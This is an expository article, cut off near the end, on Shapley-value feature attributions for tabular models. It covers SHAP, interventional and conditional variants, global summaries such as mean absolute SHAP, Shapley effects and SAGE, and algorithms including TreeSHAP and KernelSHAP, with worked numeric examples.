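# Global Shapley-value feature importance for tabular models, and what it omits about the direction and shape of effects

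## What is a Shapley value, and what does it measure in a fitted model?

A Shapley value is one participant's share of a result that several participants produced together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of groups whose members can gain by acting together. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, notes that economists and political scientists have since applied it to their own models. In machine learning, the participants are a model's inputs and the result is its prediction, so each share measures how much an input contributed to that prediction. Analysts also average the shares over a whole dataset to rank the inputs by importance.

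Tabular data has one row for each case, such as an apartment, and one column for each *feature*, such as floor area. A learning algorithm takes rows with known outcomes, such as sale prices, and produces a *fitted model*, a function $f$ that turns any row of features into a prediction. The fitted model is often an ensemble of decision trees, built with a program such as XGBoost or CatBoost. Pretrained networks now compete with these ensembles. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes one, TabPFN, which takes in the training table as context and predicts new rows without further training. The definition of a Shapley value is the same for all these models, because it only requires that we can feed rows into $f$ and read the output.

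An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model, and the two differ even for a linear model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) begins with such a model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is a global explanation because it describes feature $i$'s role in every prediction. A natural local explanation for a single row is the product $\beta_ix_i$, but this implicitly compares the row with one in which the feature equals zero, and zero may not be a meaningful baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the features are height, weight and gender. A man's gender contributes 0 to his prediction if the table codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the prediction itself is the same. Tree ensembles don't have coefficients at all. A general definition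 therefore needs an explicit choice of what to compare the row with, and a rule for dividing credit among the features, which Shapley supplied.

### Dividing a joint gain

Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees come to work, and let $v(S)$ be the profit when the set $S$ comes. Game theorists call $S$ a coalition and $v$ the *value function*. The owner knows $v$ for every coalition and wants to pay each employee for his or her contribution, but that contribution depends on who else is there. For example, a waiter earns a restaurant nothing without a cook.

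Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time in random order, credit each with the change in $v$ on arrival, and average over all orders. For a set $N$ of $d$ players, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order of the features (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders in all.

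With two players there are only two orders. Take a game in which $v(\text{none})=10$, $v(1)=14$, $v(2)=12$ and $v(\text{both})=20$.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| 2, then 1 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The shares of 6 and 4 sum to 10, the gain from no players to both. Neither share includes the initial 10, $v(\text{none})$, because subtracting it from every coalition's value leaves all marginal contributions unchanged, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out.

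With the same numbers, simpler rules don't divide the gain exactly. Giving each player what it adds alone assigns 4 and 2, which leaves 4 of the gain unassigned. Giving each player what it adds when it joins last assigns 8 and 6, which exceeds the gain by 4. The requirement that the shares sum exactly to $v(N)-v(\text{none})$ is *efficiency*, the first of four properties that together define Shapley's rule. *Symmetry* requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The *null-player* property, often called "dummy", gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. *Additivity* requires that if one game's payoff is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two. A random forest's prediction is the average of many trees' predictions, so this property lets an analyst compute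 the shares tree by tree and average them.

Only one rule has all four properties. The proof starts with a game that is worth 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $1/|T|$. Every game, once its starting value is set to zero, is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity (in a slightly stronger form that also covers the weights) determines every share. The example above is the sum of a game worth 4 that needs only player 1, a game worth 2 that needs only player 2, and a game worth 4 that needs both. The last is an *interaction*, a part of the payoff that depends on the players jointly. Shapley's rule splits it equally, so player 1 gets 4 + 2 = 6 and player 2 gets 2 + 2 = 4. Player 1 would also have gotten 6 by adding 6 alone and nothing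 jointly.

### From a prediction to a game

A fitted model is not yet a game. A game assigns a value to every subset of players, while $f$ accepts only complete rows. Chen and colleagues stress that somebody has to construct $v$ from $f$ before Shapley's formula has anything to work on. For a single prediction $f(x)$, the usual choice lets $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ have known values. With every feature known, $v$ equals $f(x)$. With none known, it equals the average prediction, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ stands for a random row. Efficiency then becomes a statement about the prediction:

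$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_d.$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named these shares SHAP values, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A *SHAP value* is a feature's Shapley share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and it can be negative.

One small model in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes the construction easy to follow by hand. It gives the probability that an applicant receives a loan: 0.900 for a man with good credit, 0.045 for a man with bad credit, 0.180 for a woman with good credit and 0 for a woman with bad credit. Half the applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two features are independent. For a woman with good credit, averaging over whatever is unknown gives these coalition values:

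| Known about her | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28125 |
| Gender only | 0.09 |
| Credit only | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.18 |

Gender lowers the prediction by 0.19125 when it comes first and by 0.36 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.275625. Credit raises the prediction by 0.25875 or 0.09, which averages to +0.174375. The two SHAP values sum to −0.10125, which is her prediction minus the average prediction. This modest gap combines a large negative contribution from gender with a smaller positive one from credit.

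With more features, analysts estimate the average from random draws. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* follows one draw for an apartment of 50 square metres on the second floor, near a park, in a building that bans cats. The model predicts €300,000 for it, against an average prediction of €310,000. To measure the cat ban's contribution when only the park and the area are known, the procedure replaces the floor with that of a randomly chosen apartment, which is on the first floor, and the prediction becomes €310,000. Replacing the cat ban with that apartment's policy, which allows cats, raises the prediction to €320,000. The ban's contribution in this draw is the difference, −€10,000. Averaging these differences over many draws and coalitions gives the estimate. In the chapter's illustration, the final contributions are +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, zero for the floor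 and −€50,000 for the ban.

The −€50,000 comes from varying the information about one apartment while the fitted model stays the same. The chapter also warns against reading it as the change that would follow from deleting the cat column and training a new model. The figure depends on the comparison group. For a penguin that a random forest classifies by sex, the chapter computes SHAP values first against all penguins and then against penguins of the same species only. Body weight becomes the reason for the low probability of "female" in the second comparison, though both sets of values are correct for their own reference data.

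### Two ways to fill in the unknown features

The loan example avoided a difficulty by making its features independent. Suppose instead that a model uses weight and height, and that only the weight is known: 110 kilograms. One can average the prediction over the heights of everybody in the data, or over the heights of people who weigh about that much. The two choices define two kinds of SHAP value. *Interventional SHAP* draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones:

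$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the row's own values for the features in $S$ and $X_{\bar S}$ holds random values for the rest. *Conditional SHAP* draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call interventional Shapley values "marginal" and conditional ones "observational". The two agree when the features are independent and in general differ otherwise. Both go back to Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP values by the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independence, which yields the interventional version. For a linear model, the interventional value is $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean.

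*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how far interventional and conditional SHAP can diverge. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to ½. Interventional SHAP assigns all of this to feature 1. Conditional SHAP assigns ¼ to each feature, because learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, and so changes the expected prediction as much as learning $x_1=1$ does.

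The null-player property still holds here, because it applies to $v$ and feature 2 is not a null player in the conditional game, even though $f$ never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness result loses its force in machine learning, since the same formula gives different answers for different value functions. The axioms determine the division for a given $v$ but not which $v$ to use, so this is a fair objection to anyone who cites them as proof that a particular set of SHAP values is the right one.

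Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional choice on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the real-world quantities affect one another, so we can find the effect of an input by setting it and leaving the others alone. However, the calculation feeds unrealistic rows into the model, such as a very heavy person with a very small waist, and $f$ may give odd outputs where it had no training data.

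Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the other features. That credit may be useful to an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden attribute by proxy, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

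Two further experiments in the same paper compare interventional and conditional SHAP. In the first, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults, and the researchers moved each applicant's features to their average values in the order that SHAP ranked them. The interventional ranking cut the predicted risk much faster. However, this test favors interventional SHAP, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in log odds that moving the feature to its mean would undo. In the second experiment, a simulated drug response depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking found more of those 40. Part of its advantage came from the model, a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Using a regression that shares weight among correlated genes weakens the case for conditional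 SHAP, because the model's own weights then spread the credit among them.

The interventional value function is also easier to compute than the conditional one, because it needs only rows from the dataset to borrow values from, while the conditional one needs distributions that nobody knows. Averaging over the rows that match the known values soon fails as more values are known, because too few rows match. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps one person in the table has. In the extreme case, described by Sundararajan and Najmi, each of a row's values is unique in the data. Knowing any single feature then leaves that row as the only match, and every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Practical methods therefore estimate the conditional expectation with a second model. In Olsen and Christensen's tests, TabPFN was the most accurate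 choice in most cases and only slightly behind the best method in the rest.

Both versions require a lot of computation to calculate directly because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty features. Software avoids evaluating them all by sampling coalitions or, for decision trees, by using the tree's structure. TreeSHAP, the widely used tree algorithm, has an interventional form and a "path-dependent" form that approximates the conditional one, so two analysts can run TreeSHAP on the same model and data and get different values.

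### Direction, shape, monotonicity and threshold

Each SHAP value is computed for a single row, whereas how a prediction responds as a feature varies is a property of the function $f$. Plotting the prediction for a row while varying one feature over its range and holding the others fixed shows this response.

*Direction* is whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases, with other features held fixed. In an apartment-price model, one would expect the predicted price to rise with floor area. The direction may differ between rows. In $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the prediction rises with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive and falls when $x_2$ is negative, so $x_1$ has no single direction. In the loan model above, good credit raises the probability for both women (from 0 to 0.180) and men (from 0.045 to 0.900), so the direction is the same, but the increase is much larger for men.

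A model is *monotone* in a feature if the feature's effect on the prediction never changes direction. If the effect is increasing, raising the feature never lowers the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The prediction can stay flat over part of the feature's range, but if it falls for even one kind of row, the model is not monotone increasing in that feature.

*Shape* is the form of the whole curve, which can be straight, curved, U-shaped or stepped. Predicted electricity use plotted against outdoor temperature might be U-shaped, with high use in frost, low use in mild weather and high use again in a heatwave. This curve has no overall direction because it falls to its lowest point and then rises. A monotone curve also has a shape. For example, predicted price might climb steeply with area up to 80 square metres and gently after that.

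A *threshold* is a feature value at which the prediction jumps or its slope changes sharply. For example, predicted default risk might stay at 5% until debt reaches 40% of income, then jump to 12% and stay there. The bend at 80 square metres is also a threshold, because the slope changes there even though the prediction doesn't jump. The term is harder to apply to tree ensembles, because every split in a tree compares a feature with a cut-off and so creates a small step. A curve from a large ensemble may have hundreds of these steps, and the analyst has to judge which are large enough to count as thresholds.

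## How do many Shapley values become one global number per feature?

A dataset with 10,000 rows and 20 features yields 200,000 SHAP values, one for each feature in each row. To get one score per feature, an analyst can summarise each feature's column of SHAP values, for example by its average size. Alternatively, the analyst can define a single game for the whole dataset, whose payoff is a quantity such as the model's accuracy, and divide that payoff among the features with Shapley's formula. The two routes can give different answers even for a model as simple as

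$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_2,$$

where the features are independent and each is uniform between −1 and 1.

### Summarising SHAP values row by row

The most common summary is *mean absolute SHAP*. For feature $j$ in a dataset of $n$ rows, it is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|,$$

where $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the feature's SHAP value in row $i$. In the example, both features average zero, so their SHAP values are simply $2x_1$ and $x_2$. The absolute value of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 averages ½. The scores are therefore 1 and 0.5, or 67% and 33% of their total.

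Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel. When the features are independent, each feature's SHAP values average exactly zero over the population, so a plain average could not rank them. Taking absolute values makes every score nonnegative but discards the signs. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a model of bike rentals in which temperature and year have by far the highest scores, but the bar chart doesn't show the direction of either effect.

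Mean absolute SHAP has the same units as the prediction, so the scores in that chart are numbers of bikes. If a classifier's SHAP values are in log odds, its scores are too. The scores have no fixed total. In the example they sum to 1.5, although the predictions differ from their mean by only about 1.08 on average, because the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ partly cancel in many rows. The 67% is a share of the summed scores, not of the model's variance or accuracy.

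The formula also doesn't use the actual outcomes, so a feature that moves the predictions a lot gets a high mean absolute SHAP even if it moves them away from the truth. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish scores on the prediction scale, such as this one, from scores that measure a change in the model's error.

Another possible summary is the variance of each feature's SHAP values. In the example, it equals 4/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$, or 80% and 20% of the total. Because variance is in squared units, the ratio between the features is 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Taking square roots would restore the 2 to 1 ratio.

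Ranking features by the variance of their SHAP values instead of the mean absolute value can also reverse their order. Suppose an additive model has one feature that shifts every prediction up or down by 1, with equal probability, and another that adds 10 in a random 5% of rows. The second feature's SHAP values are +9.5 in those rows and −0.5 in the rest. Its mean absolute SHAP is 0.95, slightly below the first feature's 1, but its variance is 4.75, compared with 1 for the first feature. Someone who cares about rare, large effects may therefore prefer the variance.

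### Dividing one payoff for the whole dataset

Before SHAP values existed, statisticians were already dividing a global payoff among features: $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. The increase in $R^2$ from adding a predictor depends on which predictors are already in the regression, so Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averaged it over all orders of entry. Lipovetsky and Conklin used the Shapley value for the same purpose in 2001. Shapley's formula applies with $v(S)=R^2_S$, the $R^2$ of a regression on only the predictors in $S$.

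Suppose a regression has an $R^2$ of 0.5 with one predictor alone, 0.4 with another alone, and 0.6 with both. The first predictor adds 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the order, so its share is the average, 0.35. The second adds 0.4 or 0.1, so its share is 0.25. The shares are unitless and sum to the full model's $R^2$. They cannot be negative on the data used for fitting, because an extra predictor never worsens a least-squares fit. However, the method needs a separate regression for every subset of predictors.

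*Shapley effects* divide the variance of the model's own output. Here the value function is

$$v(S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr),$$

the variance of the expected prediction as the known features change from row to row. It is zero when nothing is known and $\operatorname{Var}(f(X))$ when everything is, so the effects sum to the variance of the predictions. They are in squared units and never negative, since learning another feature cannot reduce the variance of the expected prediction. In the example, $x_1$ adds 4/3 in either order and $x_2$ adds 1/3, so the split is again 80/20.

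The match with the variance of the SHAP values holds here because the features are independent and don't interact. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, write a SHAP value as the feature's main effect plus an equal share of each interaction that involves it. With independent features, the variance of $f$ also splits into a separate amount $V_S$ for each main effect or interaction. Feature $j$'s Shapley effect is then the sum of $V_S/|S|$ over the terms that include $j$, whereas the variance of its SHAP values is the sum of $V_S/|S|^2$. For the product $x_1x_2$, with the same uniform features, the variance of the predictions is 1/9. Each Shapley effect is 1/18, but each feature's SHAP values have variance 1/36, so the two variances add up to only half the total. Mean absolute SHAP and the variance of SHAP values both summarise an interaction after the Shapley formula has divided it among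 the features. Shapley effects divide the variance itself, so they add up to the full variance of the predictions.

A *SAGE value* is a feature's share of the reduction in the model's prediction error. The name, short for "Shapley additive global importance", comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Let $f_S(X_S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, $Y$ the true outcome, and $\ell$ a loss function such as squared error. The payoff is

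$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],$$

where $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. SAGE values have the units of the loss, for example squared euros for a price model under squared error, and sum to the total reduction in loss compared with predicting the average for everyone. The fitted model stays the same throughout, so the method needs no retraining. Like SHAP values, SAGE values have a conditional and an interventional version.

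If $f$ is the true conditional mean of $Y$ and the loss is squared error, conditional SAGE values equal Shapley effects. In the example, they are again 4/3 and 1/3. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the matching large-sample result: if the fitted model converges to the best predictor under squared error, its conditional SAGE values converge to that predictor's Shapley importance scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses the name SAGE for a different game, with payoff $-\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-f_S(X_S))^2]$, in which the model's output replaces the outcome. This payoff differs from that of Shapley effects only by the constant $\operatorname{Var}(f(X))$, so it produces the same scores.

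A SAGE value can be negative when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is still $f=2x_1+x_2$, but the true outcome is $2x_1$. Learning $x_1$ still reduces the expected squared error by 4/3, but learning $x_2$ now increases it by 1/3. These changes are the same whichever feature is learned first, so the SAGE values are 4/3 and −1/3. Mean absolute SHAP and the Shapley effects stay the same because the model has not changed. A negative SAGE value therefore means the feature makes the predictions less accurate. It doesn't show whether predictions fall as the feature rises.

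The table gives the results for the example when $f$ is the true conditional mean and the outcome has no noise. The $R^2$ entry is for a regression on unlimited data.

| Score | Units | Scores sum to | Can it be negative? | Scores for $2x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Prediction | No fixed total | No | 1 and 0.5 |
| Variance of SHAP values | Prediction squared | The model's variance, if features are independent and don't interact | No | 4/3 and 1/3 |
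| Shapley division of $R^2$ | None | $R^2$ | Not in least-squares regression on the fitting data | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Shapley effects | Prediction squared | The model's variance | No | 4/3 and 1/3 |
| SAGE, squared error | Outcome squared | Reduction in expected loss | Yes | 4/3 and 1/3 |

The two routes are connected because Shapley values are additive. A SAGE value is the average, over rows, of a feature's Shapley share of the reduction in each row's loss, so an analyst could compute SAGE by explaining the loss row by row and averaging with the signs kept. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) plots such loss shares over time for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error during training and early in a simulated deployment, but later increased it because changes in technology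 and staffing had altered how long the treatment takes.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a value function derived from the tree. Consider a tree trained on 1,000 people. The first split sends the 600 people under 40 to a leaf that predicts 10. The other 400 reach a split on income, which sends the 100 with low incomes to a leaf that predicts 50 and the 300 with high incomes to a leaf that predicts 20. For a 45-year-old with a low income, the path-dependent form of TreeSHAP follows the person's own branch at a split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the predictions from both branches, weighted by the number of training rows in each.

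| Known | Calculation | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 | 17 |
| Age | 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 | 27.5 |
| Income | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 | 26 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

Age adds 10.5 or 24, depending on the order in which the features are added, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.25. Income adds 9 or 22.5, which averages to 15.75. The third line of the table shows why this form only approximates conditional SHAP. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the proportions of younger and older people in the whole training set, whereas conditional SHAP would use the proportions among people with low incomes, which the tree doesn't record.

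Repeating this calculation for every coalition would take exponential time. TreeSHAP avoids this because Shapley's weights depend only on the size of a coalition. As it descends the tree, the algorithm keeps one total for each coalition size, the weighted proportion of coalitions of that size that reach the current node. It updates the totals when the path splits on a new feature. If the path splits on the same feature again, the algorithm undoes the earlier update before making the new one. At each leaf, it removes the path's features from the totals one at a time to find each feature's contribution, then adds up the contributions over leaves and trees.

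The running time for one row is proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, $TLD^2$ is about 2.3 million, regardless of the number of features. By comparison, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work for any model would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease dataset.

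Later algorithms are faster still. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) treats each leaf as a small game in which each known feature multiplies the leaf's contribution by a fixed factor. The leaf that predicts 50 starts at 0.1 × 50 = 5. Knowing the person's age multiplies this by 2.5, because 40% of the rows pass the age split, and knowing the income multiplies it by 4. If income is known with probability $p$, learning age adds 5 × 1.5 × (1 + 3$p$) on average. Averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1, this is 18.75, which is age's Shapley value at this leaf. The other two leaves contribute −6 and 4.5, so the total is again 17.25.

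With many features the expression is a longer polynomial in $p$, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating it at eight fixed points is as accurate as single precision allows. Their program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models. XGBoost's code now includes the CPU version, so users get the speed-up without changing their programs.

Faster algorithms have sometimes been less accurate. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) notes that the first version of Linear TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm, was less numerically stable than its successor. The efficiency property provides a simple check, since exact Shapley values must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses this check in its benchmarks. On text-classification models with trees up to 100 levels deep, its algorithm ran 15 to 30 times faster than the standard implementation.

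The interventional form of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from a set of background rows. It compares each explained row with every background row, so explaining $n$ rows against $m$ background rows takes time proportional to $mn$. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) calls this the main drawback of the `shap` package for interventional values. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) removed it with WOODELF, an algorithm that turns the path to each leaf into a logical condition. In the paper's example, the explained patient is 35 with a sugar level of 60, and the background patient is 60 with a level of 80. One leaf, worth 4, requires an age below 55 and a sugar level of at least 75. A mixture of the two patients reaches it only if age comes from the explained patient and sugar from the background patient. For that leaf, a short formula gives age a value of +2 and sugar a value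 of −2.

WOODELF took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU to explain 3 million rows with 127 features, using 5 million background rows. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. Large background sets are therefore no longer a reason to prefer the path-dependent form, which Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function.

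Tree structure also makes it practical to divide $R^2$ into Shapley shares without refitting. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, expand the squared error $(y-m_S)^2$ into $y^2-2ym_S+m_S^2$, where $m_S$ is the tree's prediction from the features in $S$. The first term is the same for every coalition, so it adds nothing to any feature's share. TreeSHAP gives the Shapley shares of $m_S$, and a similar calculation over pairs of leaves gives those of $m_S^2$. For boosted trees, the method repeats this for each tree, replacing $y$ with the error left over from the earlier trees.

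Jiang and colleagues applied it to an XGBoost model of house prices in 20,640 Californian census areas, which had an $R^2$ of 0.765. Median income received 0.466 of this, proximity to the ocean 0.115, longitude 0.067 and latitude 0.059, and the other five features shared the remaining 0.057. The package also reports the square root of each share as a "generalized correlation coefficient", about 0.68 for income. This coefficient is never negative, so unlike an ordinary correlation, it does not show the direction of a linear association.

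### KernelSHAP

For models without a tree structure, Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which needs only the model's predictions. It treats Shapley values as the coefficients of a weighted regression. Each coalition is one observation, its value $v(S)$ is the outcome, and the predictors are zeros and ones that record which features it contains. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

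The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the solution to match both exactly. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a coalition of one or three features and 1/8 for a coalition of two.

The two-player game of the previous section, whose Shapley values were 6 and 4, illustrates this. Relative to the starting value, player 1 alone is worth 4, player 2 alone 2, and both together 10. The regression therefore finds the two numbers that sum to 10 and are as close as possible to 4 and 2. Since 10 is 4 more than 4 + 2, least squares adds 2 to each number, which gives 6 and 4.

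In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the coalitions. It estimates each sampled $v(S)$ from background rows, as interventional SHAP does, and then solves the regression. Because it estimates all features' Shapley values together, it needs fewer model evaluations than sampling each feature separately. A global score still takes a lot of computation. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, explaining one row takes 200,000 predictions, and explaining 10,000 rows takes two billion.

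### Sampling SAGE values

The SAGE algorithm avoids explaining each row accurately. It spreads its work over many rows and goes through the following steps:

1. Draw a random row with its outcome, and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the average prediction and record its loss.
3. Make the next feature in the order known, fill in the features that are still unknown with values from several background rows, and average the resulting predictions.
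4. Compute the loss of this averaged prediction, and credit the feature with the decrease since the previous step.
5. Continue through all the features, then repeat with new rows and orders and average each feature's credits.

For $f=2x_1+x_2$ and a row where both features are 0.5 and the outcome is 1.5, the loss starts at 2.25. Adding $x_1$ moves the prediction to 1 and cuts the loss to 0.25, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 2. Adding $x_2$ then cuts the loss to zero, so $x_2$ gets a credit of 0.25. The opposite order would credit $x_2$ with 1.25 and $x_1$ with 1, but the algorithm doesn't need to try both orders on the same row because other draws cover both orders.

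The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of draws. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction of the range of the scores, such as 1%. The standard errors also give intervals around the scores, but Burk and colleagues don't present these as statistical inference, because nobody has established how often they contain the true value. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate interventional SAGE values, although their paper defines SAGE by the conditional formula.

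Those 2020 experiments used five datasets: bank marketing, bike rentals, credit quality, breast cancer subtypes and MNIST (handwritten digits). The main test measured how well the summed scores of a set of features predict the performance of a model trained on that set alone. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of features for each dataset (1,500 for MNIST), trained a new model on each set, and correlated its performance with the summed scores. They compared SAGE with simpler methods, including shuffling one column at a time (permutation), retraining without one feature (ablation), and training on one feature alone (univariate).

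| Method | Bank | Bikes | Credit | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Univariate | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Ablation | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE came first on three datasets and very close to first on the other two, but its lead over permutation was never more than 0.003. This test therefore gives little reason to choose SAGE, which needs more computation. The results show more clearly that ablation fails when there are many features, because a retrained model can usually make up for the loss of one.

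In another test, the researchers corrupted the bank data by shifting the month code by one. The month's SAGE value dropped well below its level in the uncorrupted data. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't use the outcomes, so it can't directly show that a feature has stopped helping.

Covert and colleagues also computed the same SAGE values by averaging local explanations of the loss. This took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as SAGE's direct estimate, because it estimates each row's values precisely before averaging them. They acknowledge that less precise local explanations would have narrowed the gap. They compared SAGE with sampled explanations of the loss, so the result doesn't imply that SAGE is faster than mean absolute SHAP from TreeSHAP.

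### Tabular foundation models

One way to compute conditional SHAP is to use a second model to predict $f(x)$ from the known features of each coalition. Until recently, accurate estimates required training a separate regression for every coalition, but with TabPFN only the table given as context has to change.

On a dataset of abalone measurements with eight features (256 coalitions), Olsen and Christensen cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes and reduced the error by 3.3% compared with the previous best method, although they used a graphics processor and the earlier study did not. On census data with 14 features (16,384 coalitions), TabPFN took three days, while a slightly more accurate tree-based method took 35. With one pass through the network instead of an average of eight, TabPFN took about 11 hours and was nearly as accurate. These times were for only 162 explained rows, so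 a global average over thousands of rows would still take a long time to compute. TabPFN also did worse when the model being explained was a tree ensemble, because its predictions are smoother than a tree's stepped predictions.

Other researchers have trained foundation models to produce explanations. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes ShapPFN, which was trained on 256,000 synthetic datasets with an extra loss for its SHAP values. This adds computation during pretraining but not during later use. ShapPFN predicted about as well as a random forest on a standard collection of classification tasks, but less well than TabPFN. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate feature importance without access to the fitted model. This could help someone who can't run the model, but the estimates rely on patterns learned from other datasets, whereas TreeSHAP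 and KernelSHAP use the model itself.

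## What does it mean when one feature scores higher than another?

Within one model and one dataset, all mean absolute SHAP scores have the same unit, so an analyst can rank them. If a price model gives floor area a score of €30,000 and building age a score of €15,000, floor area's contributions are twice as large on average. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that such ratios mean much. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a value ten times as large makes a feature ten times as important. They were discussing Shapley shares of prediction error. Mean absolute SHAP is easier to interpret, because 7.2 is an average contribution in the prediction's own unit, such as euros or bikes. But it is still an average of shares, so if a feature interacts with others, its score isn't the amount a prediction would change if that feature were altered.

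A feature's score depends on the dataset, even when the model stays the same. For a feature with a linear effect, the score is the size of the slope times the feature's average distance from its mean. With a slope of 1, a feature spread uniformly between −1 and 1 scores 0.5. If the feature is spread uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 in another dataset, it scores 0.05. In a mortality model, age might therefore score high on data from a general hospital and low on data from a ward where all the patients are in their seventies.

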